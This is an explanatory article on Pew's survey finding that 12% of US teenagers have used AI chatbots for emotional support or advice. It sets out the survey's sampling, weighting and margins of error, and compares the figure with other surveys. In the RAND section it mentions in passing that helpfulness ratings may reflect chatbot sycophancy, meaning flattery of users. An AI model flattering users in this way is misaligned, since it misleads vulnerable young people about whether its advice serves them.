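# Teenagers' Use of AI Chatbots for Emotional Support: Pew's February 2026 Survey

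## What Pew asked teenagers and what it found

In February 2026, Pew Research Center reported that 12% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had at some point used an AI chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) drew both figures from an online survey of 1,458 teenagers and one parent of each.

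Pew is an American polling and research organisation that studies politics, religion, the news media and technology. It describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no positions on policy. The Pew Charitable Trusts owns it and provides most of its money. Pew has surveyed teenagers about technology since at least 2014, but it started asking about chatbots much more recently.

### What an AI chatbot is

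An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned language patterns from enormous amounts of text and writes a reply by predicting which words are likely to come next. Nobody writes the replies beforehand, and even the developers cannot know exactly how a chatbot will answer a given message. The same program can respond to questions about chemistry or a break-up.

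JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, defines the two main kinds. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, helps with a broad range of tasks, including searching, summarising, drafting and writing code. Companies design and market companion chatbots for emotional support or social interaction, often with personalities that adapt to the user. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) gives CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as examples. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people, describes AI companions as "digital friends or characters".

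These definitions depend on what the company is selling, which can be quite different from what the user does with the product. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told a reporter for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that he uses chatbots to practise test questions. He was also so afraid of failing one of his first chemistry tests that he kept asking ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant by any definition, for reassurance that he would be OK. JCOTS concludes from cases like this that lawmakers gain little by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company, because the risks come from the underlying model and from design features that both share.

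Pew's questions referred to "artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", which groups two general assistants with a service for talking with invented characters. A teenager who reported getting emotional support or advice could have had any of these or another chatbot in mind, and Pew did not ask which. ChatGPT is the most likely, because far more teenagers use it than any other chatbot.

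### One survey, two reports

The survey ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025, and Pew published the chatbot results in two instalments.

The first report, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), appeared on 9 December 2025 and found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots. About three in ten teenagers use them daily, including 16% who do so several times a day or almost constantly. Pew had not previously asked teenagers about their overall chatbot use. Its earlier surveys asked about the use of ChatGPT for schoolwork, which doubled from 13% of teenagers in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story.

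Pew's December 2025 report covered how many teenagers use chatbots, how often, and which ones, but had no results on what they use them for. The headline of Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* linked the numbers to mental health before Pew had published its figures on emotional support or advice. There were other grounds for concern, since several AI companies already faced legal action over teenagers' use of their chatbots.

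On 24 February 2026, Pew published teenagers' answers about what they use chatbots for. The 64% and 12% figures come from the same teenagers, surveyed in the same fortnight, so the difference between them does not show a change over time.

By December 2026 the survey is more than a year old, and newer research points to wide and frequent use. In October 2026 Common Sense Media's research arm published a survey of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises the results: 77% of teenagers had ever used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. NPR also reported on a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, in which 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. Neither the 77% nor the 90% can be compared with Pew's 64% to measure growth, because the questions differ,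 and the JED figure also covers different ages. Pew returned to the subject in August 2026, when Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health support. That finding measures opinion, so it does not update the 12%.

### Eight uses and two bases

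Pew first asked teenagers how much they had heard about AI chatbots, and 5% had heard nothing at all. It asked the rest whether they ever use one. Pew then asked only the 894 who said yes whether they had ever used chatbots for each of eight purposes, including emotional support or advice. For each purpose, they could answer "Yes, I have" or "No, I have not". The purposes appeared in random order, so position in the list did not systematically favor any of them.

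McClain and colleagues give the results on two bases, a base being the group of which a percentage is taken:

| Have ever used AI chatbots to or for … | All teenagers (%) | Teenagers who use chatbots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 57 | 89 |
| Get help with schoolwork | 54 | 85 |
| Fun or entertainment | 47 | 74 |
| Summarize an article, book or video | 42 | 65 |
| Create or edit images or videos | 38 | 59 |
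| Get news | 19 | 30 |
| Casual conversation | 16 | 25 |
| Get emotional support or advice | 12 | 18 |

Both columns report the same answers, but the left gives percentages of all teenagers and the right gives percentages of those who use chatbots. The left column therefore includes the 36% who do not use chatbots or have not heard of them, and counts them as not having done the activity. Multiplying a figure in the right column by the 64% who use chatbots gives the figure in the left. For example, 18% of 64% is 11.5%, which rounds to 12%.

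The 12% figure for all teenagers is the right one for estimating how common the practice is in a typical high school, while someone studying how chatbot users spend their time, such as a product designer, needs the 18% figure for users. It is misleading to report the 18% as a share of "teens" or to compare one survey's figure for users with another's figure for all teenagers. The 18% of users is also easy to confuse with an unrelated result, the 18% of parents who told Pew they would be OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

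Emotional support or advice is the least common of the eight uses in both columns, and nearly five times as many teenagers have used a chatbot for schoolwork. Still, nearly one in five chatbot users (18%) have turned to one for emotional support or advice.

### What "ever" covers

All eight figures measure whether teenagers have ever done something, not how often or how recently they did it. A girl who typed one message after a bad day in ninth grade counts the same as a boy who talks to a chatbot every night before sleeping.

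The share of teenagers who have ever used a chatbot for something doesn't show how much they use it. Pew found that 54% had used one for schoolwork, and asked them how much of their schoolwork they did that way. Of all teenagers, 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little. So fewer than one in five of those who had ever used a chatbot for schoolwork used it for most of the work. Pew has published no such breakdown for emotional support or advice, nor any findings on whether the support helped. It may have asked more than it has released, since it marked several places in the published questionnaire where it is holding questions back. Applying the schoolwork proportions to emotional support would be guesswork, because teenagers may turn to a chatbot for support more or less often than for schoolwork.

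The wording also has a smaller effect in the opposite direction, because the screening question is in the present tense. A teenager who had confided in a chatbot for a month, then stopped using chatbots altogether, could truthfully answer "No, I do not" and would never have seen the list of purposes. The number of such teenagers is unknown, but it was probably small because chatbot use was spreading so fast.

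### Three mistakes to avoid

The most common misreading replaces "have used" with "rely on". For example, the news digest *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots* quotes The Hill as writing that 12% of respondents "rely on AI for emotional support or advice". Pew did not ask about reliance. If the teenagers' answers are accurate, at most 12% rely on chatbots for this purpose.

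The same verb appears in the headline of *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (Figueroa, 2026), an opinion article by Caroline Figueroa, a doctor who researches technology and youth mental health. Her figure comes from a study other than Pew's, in which nearly one in five young people turned to chatbots for mental health advice. She also cites her own interviews with teenagers, several of whom described going to a chatbot before a parent or friend. Interviews can show that some teenagers do this and how they explain it, but not how often the 12% in Pew's survey do it.

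The figure counts teenagers who chose the answer option "Get emotional support or advice", which Pew did not define. The option does not mention therapy, a diagnosis, symptoms or a crisis, so the figure is not a count of teenagers who get therapy from a chatbot or who have a mental illness. The word "advice" may make the option much broader, because a teenager could take it to mean emotional advice or advice of any sort. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that when she feels overwhelmed by tasks, she has a chatbot help her put them in order. Whether that counts as emotional support or advice is arguable, and the teenagers in Pew's sample had to decide such cases for themselves.

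Pew's 12% also combines teenagers who have friends or family to talk to with those who have only a chatbot, a distinction that matters to clinicians. In CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*, Amber Childs, a psychiatry professor at Yale, said that most teenagers use the technology for mundane daily tasks, and that parents need to find out whether a child is using it "in the absence of other sources of connection".

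Pew asked about each purpose separately, and a teenager could say yes to both, so the 12% who sought emotional support or advice and the 16% who chatted casually cannot simply be added together. The share who used chatbots in at least one of these ways could be as low as 16%, if everyone who sought support also chatted casually, or as high as 28%, if no one did both. It is probably well below 28%, since a teenager who confides in a chatbot seems more likely than average to chat with it too. Pew has not published the overlap.

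### How Pew and the press presented the figure

McClain and colleagues briefly covered casual conversation and emotional support or advice after the more common uses, and immediately added that "majorities of teens report not doing these things." This is correct, and at least 72% of teenagers had done neither, even if none had done both. But the majorities include teenagers who don't use chatbots. Only 48% of all teenagers answered no to casual conversation, and the rest of that majority is the 36% who weren't asked because they don't use chatbots. Among chatbot users alone, 74% said no to casual conversation and 81% to emotional support or advice, so the majorities still hold.

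Most of the report concerns schoolwork, cheating and how teenagers expect AI to affect society. Colleen McClain, its first author, told Courthouse News Service (*Survey*, 2026) that the education results were the most revealing. Several large outlets followed that emphasis. The New York Times story put schoolwork in its headline and gave the 12% a single sentence. Fortune's *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) led with homework and parents who do not know about it. CBS News opened with the gap between parents' and teenagers' answers.

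Others focused on the 12%, including the commentary in MediaPost's *Generation AI, And Their Parents Too*, which opens with it. The columnist concedes that the figure is "a small part of the new study" but then calls this the first generation to be emotionally connected to machine intelligence. A yes-or-no question to which 81% of chatbot users answered no is weak support for that claim. The columnist kept the word "advice", but Pew left it out of its own subtitle, which reads that 12% of teenagers "say they've gotten emotional support".

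## How the 12% figure was produced, and how it became three million

Pollsters have no list of American teenagers to sample from. Pew reached the 1,458 teenagers it surveyed through their parents in KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take online surveys for the polling company Ipsos.

Ipsos recruits the panel by random selection instead of taking volunteers. It originally dialled random telephone numbers, and since 2009 it has drawn random addresses from a US Postal Service file. By one estimate, that file covers as much as 98% of the population, though McClain and colleagues note that some studies put coverage in the low 90s. Ipsos gives households without internet access a connection, and a device if they need one. A survey open to anyone would attract people who spend a lot of time online. It would also have no margin of error in the usual sense, because statisticians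 can calculate one only when they know each person's chance of selection.

### From 3,516 invitations to 1,458 pairs

On 25 September 2025, Ipsos invited a random sample of 3,516 panel members who had said in an earlier survey that they had a child aged 13 to 17. Parents who responded confirmed that they did, answered questions about their teenager and decided whether Ipsos could contact the teenager. If a family had more than one teenager, the survey covered one chosen at random. The teenager then filled in a separate questionnaire, and Ipsos counted the pair only if both finished. Panel members earned $10 for completing the survey, or $40 if they were non-Hispanic Black, a group Pew especially wanted to encourage to take part.

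| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Panel members invited | 3,516 |
| Did not complete the screening questions | 1,185 |
| Screened out as ineligible | 264 |
| Eligible parents | 2,067 |
| Parent did not consent to contact with the teenager | 449 |
| Teenager never started | 112 |
| Teenager started but did not finish | 45 |
| Removed for skipping a third or more of the questions | 3 |
| Completed pairs | 1,458 |

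Parents account for most of the losses, since about 90% of teenagers completed the survey once a parent had agreed. Pew lists the 449 parents among panel members who "broke off before completing survey", so some may have quit before reaching the consent question without ever refusing.

Pew reports a response rate of 45% for this survey. Pew divided the 1,458 completed pairs by 3,252, the number of people invited minus the 264 found to be ineligible. This is cautious because it assumes that all 1,185 people who never completed the screening questions had an eligible teenager. If 89% of them did, the same share as among those who answered, the response rate would be 47%.

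The cumulative response rate is much lower, at 1.2%, because it also counts people who never joined the panel or later dropped out. On average, 8% of those whom Ipsos tried to recruit agreed to join, 33% of those were still active when the survey began, and 45% of the active members invited completed it. Multiplying these three rates gives 1.2%.

A rate of 1.2% sounds damning, but it does not measure how wrong the results are. The error from non-response depends on two things:

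error = share who did not take part × (rate among those who took part − rate among those who did not)

When nearly 99% are missing, the first term is close to one, so the error is about the size of the second. If teenagers in panel families use chatbots for emotional support or advice at the same rate as other teenagers, the error is zero however few took part. If their rate is two percentage points higher, Pew's figure is about two points too high. Parents who agree to take regular online surveys may be more at ease with technology than most, and their children may be too, which would push the figure up. McClain and colleagues offer no direct evidence on this, but they use weighting to correct for the differences they can observe.

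### Oversamples and weights

Pew oversampled Black and Hispanic parents, meaning it invited more of them than their share of the population, to get enough teenagers in each group for separate results. Of the 1,458 teenagers, 37% were non-Hispanic White, 34% Hispanic and 19% non-Hispanic Black. *Family structure and children's living arrangements*, a table from the Forum on Child and Family Statistics, a group of federal agencies, shows that 49% of all US children in 2022 were non-Hispanic White, 26% Hispanic and 14% non-Hispanic Black.

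Counting every teenager equally would therefore give Black and Hispanic teenagers too much influence on the national figure. Black teenagers were more likely than White or Hispanic teenagers to report getting emotional support or advice, so the oversampling alone would have raised the figure above 12%. Pew avoids this by giving each teenager a weight, a number that determines how much their answers count.

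Weighting starts with the parent. A parent who had half the usual chance of selection counts twice. The researchers adjust first for the chance of joining the panel, then for the chance of selection for this particular survey, including the oversampling. They then compare the parents with census data on age, gender, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, education, income, household size and language proficiency, and adjust for one characteristic at a time. Correcting for income slightly disturbs the balance by region, so they repeat the adjustments until the sample matches the population on every characteristic, a method called raking.

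Each teenager's weight starts from the parent's. A teenager with one eligible sibling had half the chance of being selected within the family, so that teenager counts for more. The researchers then rake the weights so that the sample matches the population aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents, on the same characteristics except education.

Raking can only correct imbalances in traits that the researchers have measured and have reliable national figures for. The list doesn't include mental health, loneliness, hours spent online or how well teenagers get on with their parents. Two 15-year-old girls from similar families in Ohio therefore count about equally, even if one is depressed and depressed girls are less likely to take part in surveys.

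### From the questions to 12%

Of the 1,458 teenagers, 1,380 had heard at least a little about AI chatbots, and Pew asked only them about using one. The 894 who said yes then got a list of eight purposes. They make up 61% of the sample, but Pew reports 64% because it weights the answers. Weighting raised the figure overall, even though it scales down the answers of Black and Hispanic teenagers, who use chatbots more than White teenagers do.

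Among the 894, a weighted 18% said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 18% of 64% is about 12% of all teenagers. Pew rounds to whole numbers, so the 18% could be anything from 17.5% to 18.5% and the 64% anything from 63.5% to 64.5%, which puts the product between 11.1% and 11.9%. Pew would have rounded anything below 11.5% down to 11%, so the unrounded figure is between 11.5% and 11.9%.

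Probably fewer than 200 teenagers in the survey said they used chatbots for emotional support. Eighteen percent of 894 is 161, and 12% of 1,458 is 175. Pew gives only weighted percentages, so the actual count could be slightly outside that range.

The form of the question also affects the result. Pew asked for a separate yes or no on each purpose, while some surveys ask people to tick whatever applies on a list. A list is easier to answer carelessly because leaving a box blank takes no effort. *Examining the Survey Setting Effect on Current E-Cigarette Use Estimates* (Chen-Sankey, Bover Manderski and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which the tick-all format nearly halved estimates of tobacco use among young people, compared with a forced-choice format. Pew's format probably picked up teenagers whom a tick-all list would have missed. Only 1% of chatbot users skipped the item on emotional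 support or advice.

### The margin of error

Pew gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for the full sample of teenagers. That margin is for results near 50%, where chance has the largest effect, so applying it to the 12% gives a range that is too wide, about 9% to 15%. Pew's report doesn't give a separate margin for the 12%, but readers can calculate one.

For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and nobody needs a weight, the margin at 95% confidence is:

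margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the result as a proportion and n is the number of people. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,458, the margin is 2.6 points. Pew's margin of 3.3 points is larger because unequal weights make a sample less precise. If some teenagers count for much more than others, the result depends heavily on their answers.

Dividing 3.3 by the unrounded 2.57 gives 1.29, and squaring that gives a design effect of about 1.65, the factor by which weighting and unequal sampling raise the variance. Pew's 1,458 teenagers therefore provide about as much precision as a simple random sample of 880. The oversamples are partly responsible, because they make the results for Black and Hispanic teenagers more precise but the national results somewhat less precise.

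For a result of 12%, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.7 points for a simple random sample. Multiplying by 1.29 raises this to 2.1 points, so the range is roughly 10% to 14%. The same calculation for the 18% of chatbot users (n = 894) gives a margin of about 3.2 points and a range of 15% to 21%.

These figures are approximate because the design effect varies from question to question, and the 1.65 comes from Pew's overall margin, not from the answers about emotional support or advice. A moderately different value would not change the margin much. If the design effect were 2, the margin would be 2.4 points.

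The 95% means that if Pew repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the result it would get by surveying every teenager in the same way. A flaw in how the survey was conducted would recur each time, even with a bigger sample. McClain and colleagues warn that question wording and practical difficulties "can introduce error or bias into the findings".

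### Errors outside the margin

Parental consent could have introduced such a bias. Of the eligible parents, 449 (22%) did not consent, and how their children would have answered is unknown. *Observational research with adolescents*, a paper on parental permission, describes a depression screening programme in which requiring parents' active permission lowered participation and disproportionately excluded high-risk students. If distressed teenagers are more likely to confide in a chatbot, losing them would make the 12% too low.

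More recent evidence is less clear. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026) followed 691 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 17 whose school changed its consent rules between two rounds of a study. In the first round, pupils took part unless their parents objected. In the second, parents had to agree, and only 51% of the pupils remained. Those who dropped out drank more alcohol. But when the researchers considered all the factors together, the predictors of dropping out were being older, being a girl and having parents with looser rules about alcohol. They concluded that the pupils who dropped out were not a particularly at-risk group. Pupils of 16 and over could decline for themselves, so the study does not isolate parents' decisions. It suggests, however, that part of the problem is an imbalance in age and gender, which Pew's weighting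 corrects.

The need for parental consent could even bias the figure upwards, since parents who refuse to let a polling company contact their child may be the same parents who restrict chatbots. By a rough calculation, if 20% of the teenagers without consent had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, instead of 12%, the figure for all eligible families would be nearly 14%. If only 6% had, it would be just under 11%. Missing consent could matter almost as much as sampling error, but correcting for it could not plausibly raise the figure from 12% to 30%.

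The survey setting probably lowers the figure. The teenagers typed their answers with no interviewer present, which helps with candour, but most of them were presumably at home. Their parents had just answered questions about the same eight uses, so they could guess what the teenagers would be asked, and most parents had told Pew they were not OK with emotional support or advice from a chatbot. *Documentation for Human Subject Review Committees* (Thomas, 2019) describes Ipsos's separate forms for parents' consent and teenagers' assent, but these forms do not prevent a parent from watching a teenager answer. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a review, cites studies in which adolescents reported less drug use when a parent was present during a household interview.

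In 2021, because of the pandemic, some American students filled in the National Youth Tobacco Survey at school and others at home. Chen-Sankey and colleagues compared the answers of 10,212 high school students and found that 15.0% of those at school reported using e-cigarettes in the past 30 days, against 8.2% of those at home. Part of this gap was probably real, since students who attended school in person saw more of their friends and had more opportunity to vape. After adjusting for sex, race and ethnicity, grade level and how much teaching in the area took place in school, the researchers still found that the odds of reporting e-cigarette use were 1.38 times as high at school as at home. They could not tell whether students at home concealed their vaping or students at school exaggerated it.

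If the same ratio applied to chatbots, Pew's 12% would have been about 16% in a classroom survey. This is only an illustration, because vaping is against the rules in most homes and schools, while many teenagers may see nothing to hide in asking ChatGPT how to deal with a friend.

The undefined wording more likely inflates the figure, because "advice" is so broad. It could also miss some people, such as a boy who complains to a chatbot about his father every evening but thinks of it as messing around. Survey researchers look for such misunderstandings in cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question. *What Teens Really Hear* (2026), a presentation by the American research company SSRS, draws on 50 of these interviews with young people aged 11 to 18. Pew got feedback on its questionnaire from two teenage reviewers and several outside experts. To find out how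 much "or advice" adds to the figure, Pew would have to give half of a sample the option without those words.

Some other teenagers may not have realised that they use an AI chatbot. Pew named ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai, and a teenager who only talks to an assistant inside a messaging app might have answered that she does not use one. She would never have seen the question about emotional support or advice. In all, 36% of teenagers did not reach that question. If one in twenty of them had in fact turned to a chatbot for support, the 12% should be nearly 14%. The true share is probably much smaller than one in twenty, because someone who confides in a program has usually noticed what it is.

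Finally, Pew's results represent only teenagers who live with their parents. In the Forum's table for 2022, about 4.6% of those aged 15 to 17 lived with no parent, most of them with grandparents or other relatives and some in foster care. Many have lost a parent or been through a family breakdown, so they may look for support elsewhere more often. Some may also have less access to devices, because children living with grandparents are more likely than average to be poor. But the group is so small that even if its rate were double that of other teenagers, the national figure would rise by only about half a point.

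### Testing the three million

Turning the percentage into a number of people introduces another source of error, the estimate of the population's size. In *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*, an April 2026 opinion article on Tech Policy Press about giving young people a say in AI policy, Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa wrote that Pew's 12% would represent "roughly 3 million US teenagers". They did not state how many teenagers they assumed there were.

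Three million is 12% of 25 million, but the United States has fewer 13- to 17-year-olds than that. The US Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) put the number at 21.9 million in July 2024. The 21.5 million who were then aged 12 to 16 are a better match for the survey, because they had reached 13 to 17 by July 2025, shortly before Pew's questions went out. This ignores migration and the small number of deaths. The US Census Bureau's *National Population by Characteristics* (2026) explains that the bureau revises the whole series with every annual release, but a routine revision would hardly add three million teenagers.

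| Assumption | Teenagers who had ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|
| 12% of 21.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Lower end of the margin, about 10% | 2.1 million |
| Upper end of the margin, about 14% | 3.0 million |
| 11.5%, the lowest result that rounds to 12% | 2.5 million |
| 12% of the 20.5 million who live with a parent | 2.5 million |

The best estimate is therefore about 2.6 million, and 3 million is at the very top of the range that sampling error allows. Fischer and colleagues may have rounded 2.6 million to the nearest million, which arguably fits their word "roughly". Or they may have used a wider age group. Twelve percent of the 26.0 million Americans aged 12 to 17 in July 2024 is 3.1 million, but Pew did not survey 12-year-olds. Either way, 3 million overstates the best estimate by about 400,000 teenagers, or 15%.

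Their description of these teenagers is a bigger problem than their arithmetic. They wrote that the 3 million use chatbots "as their emotional confidants", which suggests a continuing relationship. But Pew asked whether teenagers had ever used chatbots for emotional support, so its figure also includes those who did so only once.

Three million may nevertheless be right by December 2026. The population aged 13 to 17 has fallen to about 21.1 million, because the age groups turning 13 are smaller than those turning 18. To make 3 million, the share who have ever used a chatbot for emotional support would have to rise about two percentage points from Pew's figure, to just over 14%, in little more than a year.

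## Why other surveys report higher and lower figures

In November 2025, a few weeks after Pew's survey closed, the research organisation RAND asked young Americans a similar question and got 19.2%, compared with Pew's 12%. Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 produced 18%, 33%, 37% and 72%, and in the JED Foundation student survey that NPR covered, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. The surveys covered different groups and asked about different uses. Converting the figures to the same ages and the same base removes much, but not all, of the disagreement.

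### RAND's two surveys

RAND's surveys are the closest to Pew's in method. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. They asked whether respondents had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said yes, equivalent to about 5.4 million people nationally. Of these users, 65.5% sought advice at least monthly and 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

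For the second survey, in November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, invited 1,727 people of the same ages, and 1,009 took part. They found that 19.2% had turned to an AI chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, or about 8.2 million people nationwide. Among users, 42.8% did so at least monthly, including 10.8% at least weekly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. Most users (91.7%) found the advice helpful, with a quarter finding it very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful. Most (63.3%) had told nobody about their use. Friends were the most common confidants (28.0%), and 16.4% had told a parent, doctor, teacher or other trusted adult.

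Both papers call this behaviour "mental health advice", but the researchers asked about everyday feelings so that a 12-year-old would understand. A boy who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a driving test could truthfully say yes without thinking of his mental health. McBain and colleagues note that 19.2% is close to the 19.8% of young people who receive counselling from a professional, but say the two are not equivalent. They are also wary of the helpfulness ratings, which may partly reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

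About half of the 8.2 million were young adults rather than school-age teenagers. Use was highest among those aged 18 to 21, at 24.1%, and this group made up 40.4% of the weighted sample, which comes to about 4.2 million users.

The same numbers imply a rate of about 16% for ages 12 to 17. Young adults made up 40.4% of the sample, and 24.1% of them had sought such advice, so they contribute 9.7 percentage points to the overall 19.2%. The remaining 9.5 points come from the 59.6% of the sample aged 12 to 17, and 9.5 ÷ 0.596 is about 16%. The same calculation for early 2025, when 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 had sought such advice, gives about 8% for the younger group.

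### The other surveys

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and that about one in three had used one for social interaction and relationships. The organisation's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reported that 37% of 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems. That figure comes from a March 2026 survey, separate from the media census that the organisation published in October.

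The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed teenagers who had already used a chatbot. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of the American respondents frequently used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings. The Rithm Project, which studies young people's relationships, found that 18% used AI for personal and relational support.

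Pew asked adults a similar question in February 2026. One in ten adults said they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), as did one in five of those under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

| Survey | Field dates | Who took part | What they reported | Base | Result |
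|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, Pew | 25 Sept–9 Oct 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot to "get emotional support or advice" | All teenagers | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, RAND | Feb–March 2025 | 1,058 aged 12–21 | Ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | Everyone surveyed | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, RAND | Nov 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Everyone surveyed | 19.2% |
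| Common Sense Media, companions | 30 April–14 May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion; used one for social interaction and relationships | All teenagers | 72%; 33% |
| Common Sense Media, AI census | 18–26 March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", however rarely | Users of any kind of AI | 37% |
| Bickham and colleagues, Digital Wellness Lab | 13 Nov–31 Dec 2025 | 1,010 Americans aged 13–17 | "Often" or "almost always" use chatbots to express thoughts and feelings | Teenagers who have used a chatbot | About 30% |
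| Rithm Project | Published March 2026 | 2,383 aged 13–24 | Use AI for personal and relational support | Everyone surveyed | 18% |
| Pew Research Center, adults | 17–23 Feb 2026 | US adults | Ever use chatbots for emotional support | All adults; adults under 30 | 10%; 20% |

### Definition

Common Sense Media's 72% is the share of teenagers who had used an AI companion, not the share who had sought emotional support from one. Its definition of a companion included products such as Character.AI and Replika, and also ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them to talk about the day or share feelings. A few months later, only 64% of teenagers told Pew that they use any chatbot, so 72% would be implausible if "companion" meant only a product designed as a friend.

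The 33% is closer to Pew's subject but still much broader. According to Michael Robb, who co-wrote the Common Sense Media report, it covers conversation or social practice, emotional or mental health support, role-playing, having the companion as a friend, and romantic or flirtatious interactions. A girl who only rehearsed asking for a job counts the same as one who described her panic attacks. The share who used a companion for emotional support cannot be higher than 33% and is presumably a good deal lower.

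The 2026 census used the wording "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which is looser than Pew's "get emotional support or advice" in a different way. A teenager can discuss a problem without looking for comfort, for example by asking how to word an apology to a friend. The census also covered AI of every kind, including search summaries and writing assistants, while Pew asked only about chatbots. Common Sense Media asked how often teenagers used AI for this purpose, while Pew asked for a yes or no. The option "less than once a month" may have drawn in teenagers who could think of a single occasion but would have answered no to Pew.

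### Base

Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers, while the 37% in the census is a share of young people who use AI. Because 86% of those surveyed use AI, that is about 32% of everyone aged 9 to 17.

The census also gives an estimate for Pew's age group, 13 to 17. Among AI users, 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems. Since 89% of the younger group and 92% of the older group use AI, that amounts to 35% and 44% of all teenagers in the two groups. If each age has about the same number of teenagers, the combined figure is about 38%, three times Pew's. Because the gap remains after matching Pew's age range and counting all teenagers, it must come mostly from what the two surveys asked.

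Bickham and colleagues' 30% is a percentage of only those teenagers who have used a chatbot, so it should be compared with Pew's 18% for chatbot users, not Pew's 12% for all teenagers. The 30% is still much higher, even though Bickham and colleagues counted only frequent use and Pew counted any use.

Two surveys can also report the same figure by coincidence. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of young people who say they struggle with their mental health use generative AI for mental health support. Pew published the same figure six days later, but for teenagers in general. The two surveys measured different behaviours, so the matching figures do not show that struggling teenagers are no more likely than others to turn to a chatbot.

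### Age range

Reported use rises with age. In RAND's November survey, 10% of respondents aged 12 to 14 (23 of 229) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 (83 of 448) and about a quarter of those aged 18 to 21. A survey that includes young adults will therefore report a higher figure than Pew's even if its teenagers answer the same way.

The difference in age range may fully explain why the Rithm Project's figure is 18% and Pew's is 12%. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), an interview study of why young people confide in AI, describes the 18% as a share of "American teens". But the Rithm Project surveyed people aged 13 to 24, according to The 74, an education news site, so seven of the twelve ages covered are 18 or over. If respondents were spread evenly across those ages and 12% of those under 18 used AI for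 support, the rate among those aged 18 to 24 would have to be about 22% to produce 18% overall. That rate is between RAND's 24.1% for ages 18 to 21 and Pew's one in five for adults under 30.

Despite the match, the Rithm Project may not have measured the same thing. Fisher explains in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* that the project's researchers grouped respondents into personas by how they used AI and how connected they felt to other people. Two of these personas, together 40% of the sample, used AI only for information and tasks. If the 18% also comes from grouping people by their pattern of use, it could leave out someone who had confided in a chatbot just once, whom Pew would count.

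The pattern reverses after age 30. Pew's figure for all adults, one in ten, is half its figure for adults under 30, because older people use chatbots less for almost everything. Quoting the all-adult figure beside the 12% for teenagers makes it look as if age hardly matters.

### Time window

Most of these surveys asked whether people had ever done something, and only some asked how often. RAND found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had ever sought advice. Its frequency figures, converted to shares of that whole age group, imply that only about 8% do so at least monthly, 3% at least weekly and 1% daily or almost daily.

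The census gives higher figures at every frequency. Of all those aged 9 to 17, about 20% discuss feelings or personal problems with AI at least monthly, 11% at least weekly and 4% daily. One-time use that teenagers later forgot cannot explain these results, so part of the difference between the census and the other surveys is in regular use. Most young people would still talk to a person first about their feelings or personal problems, with 56% choosing a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% an AI chatbot.

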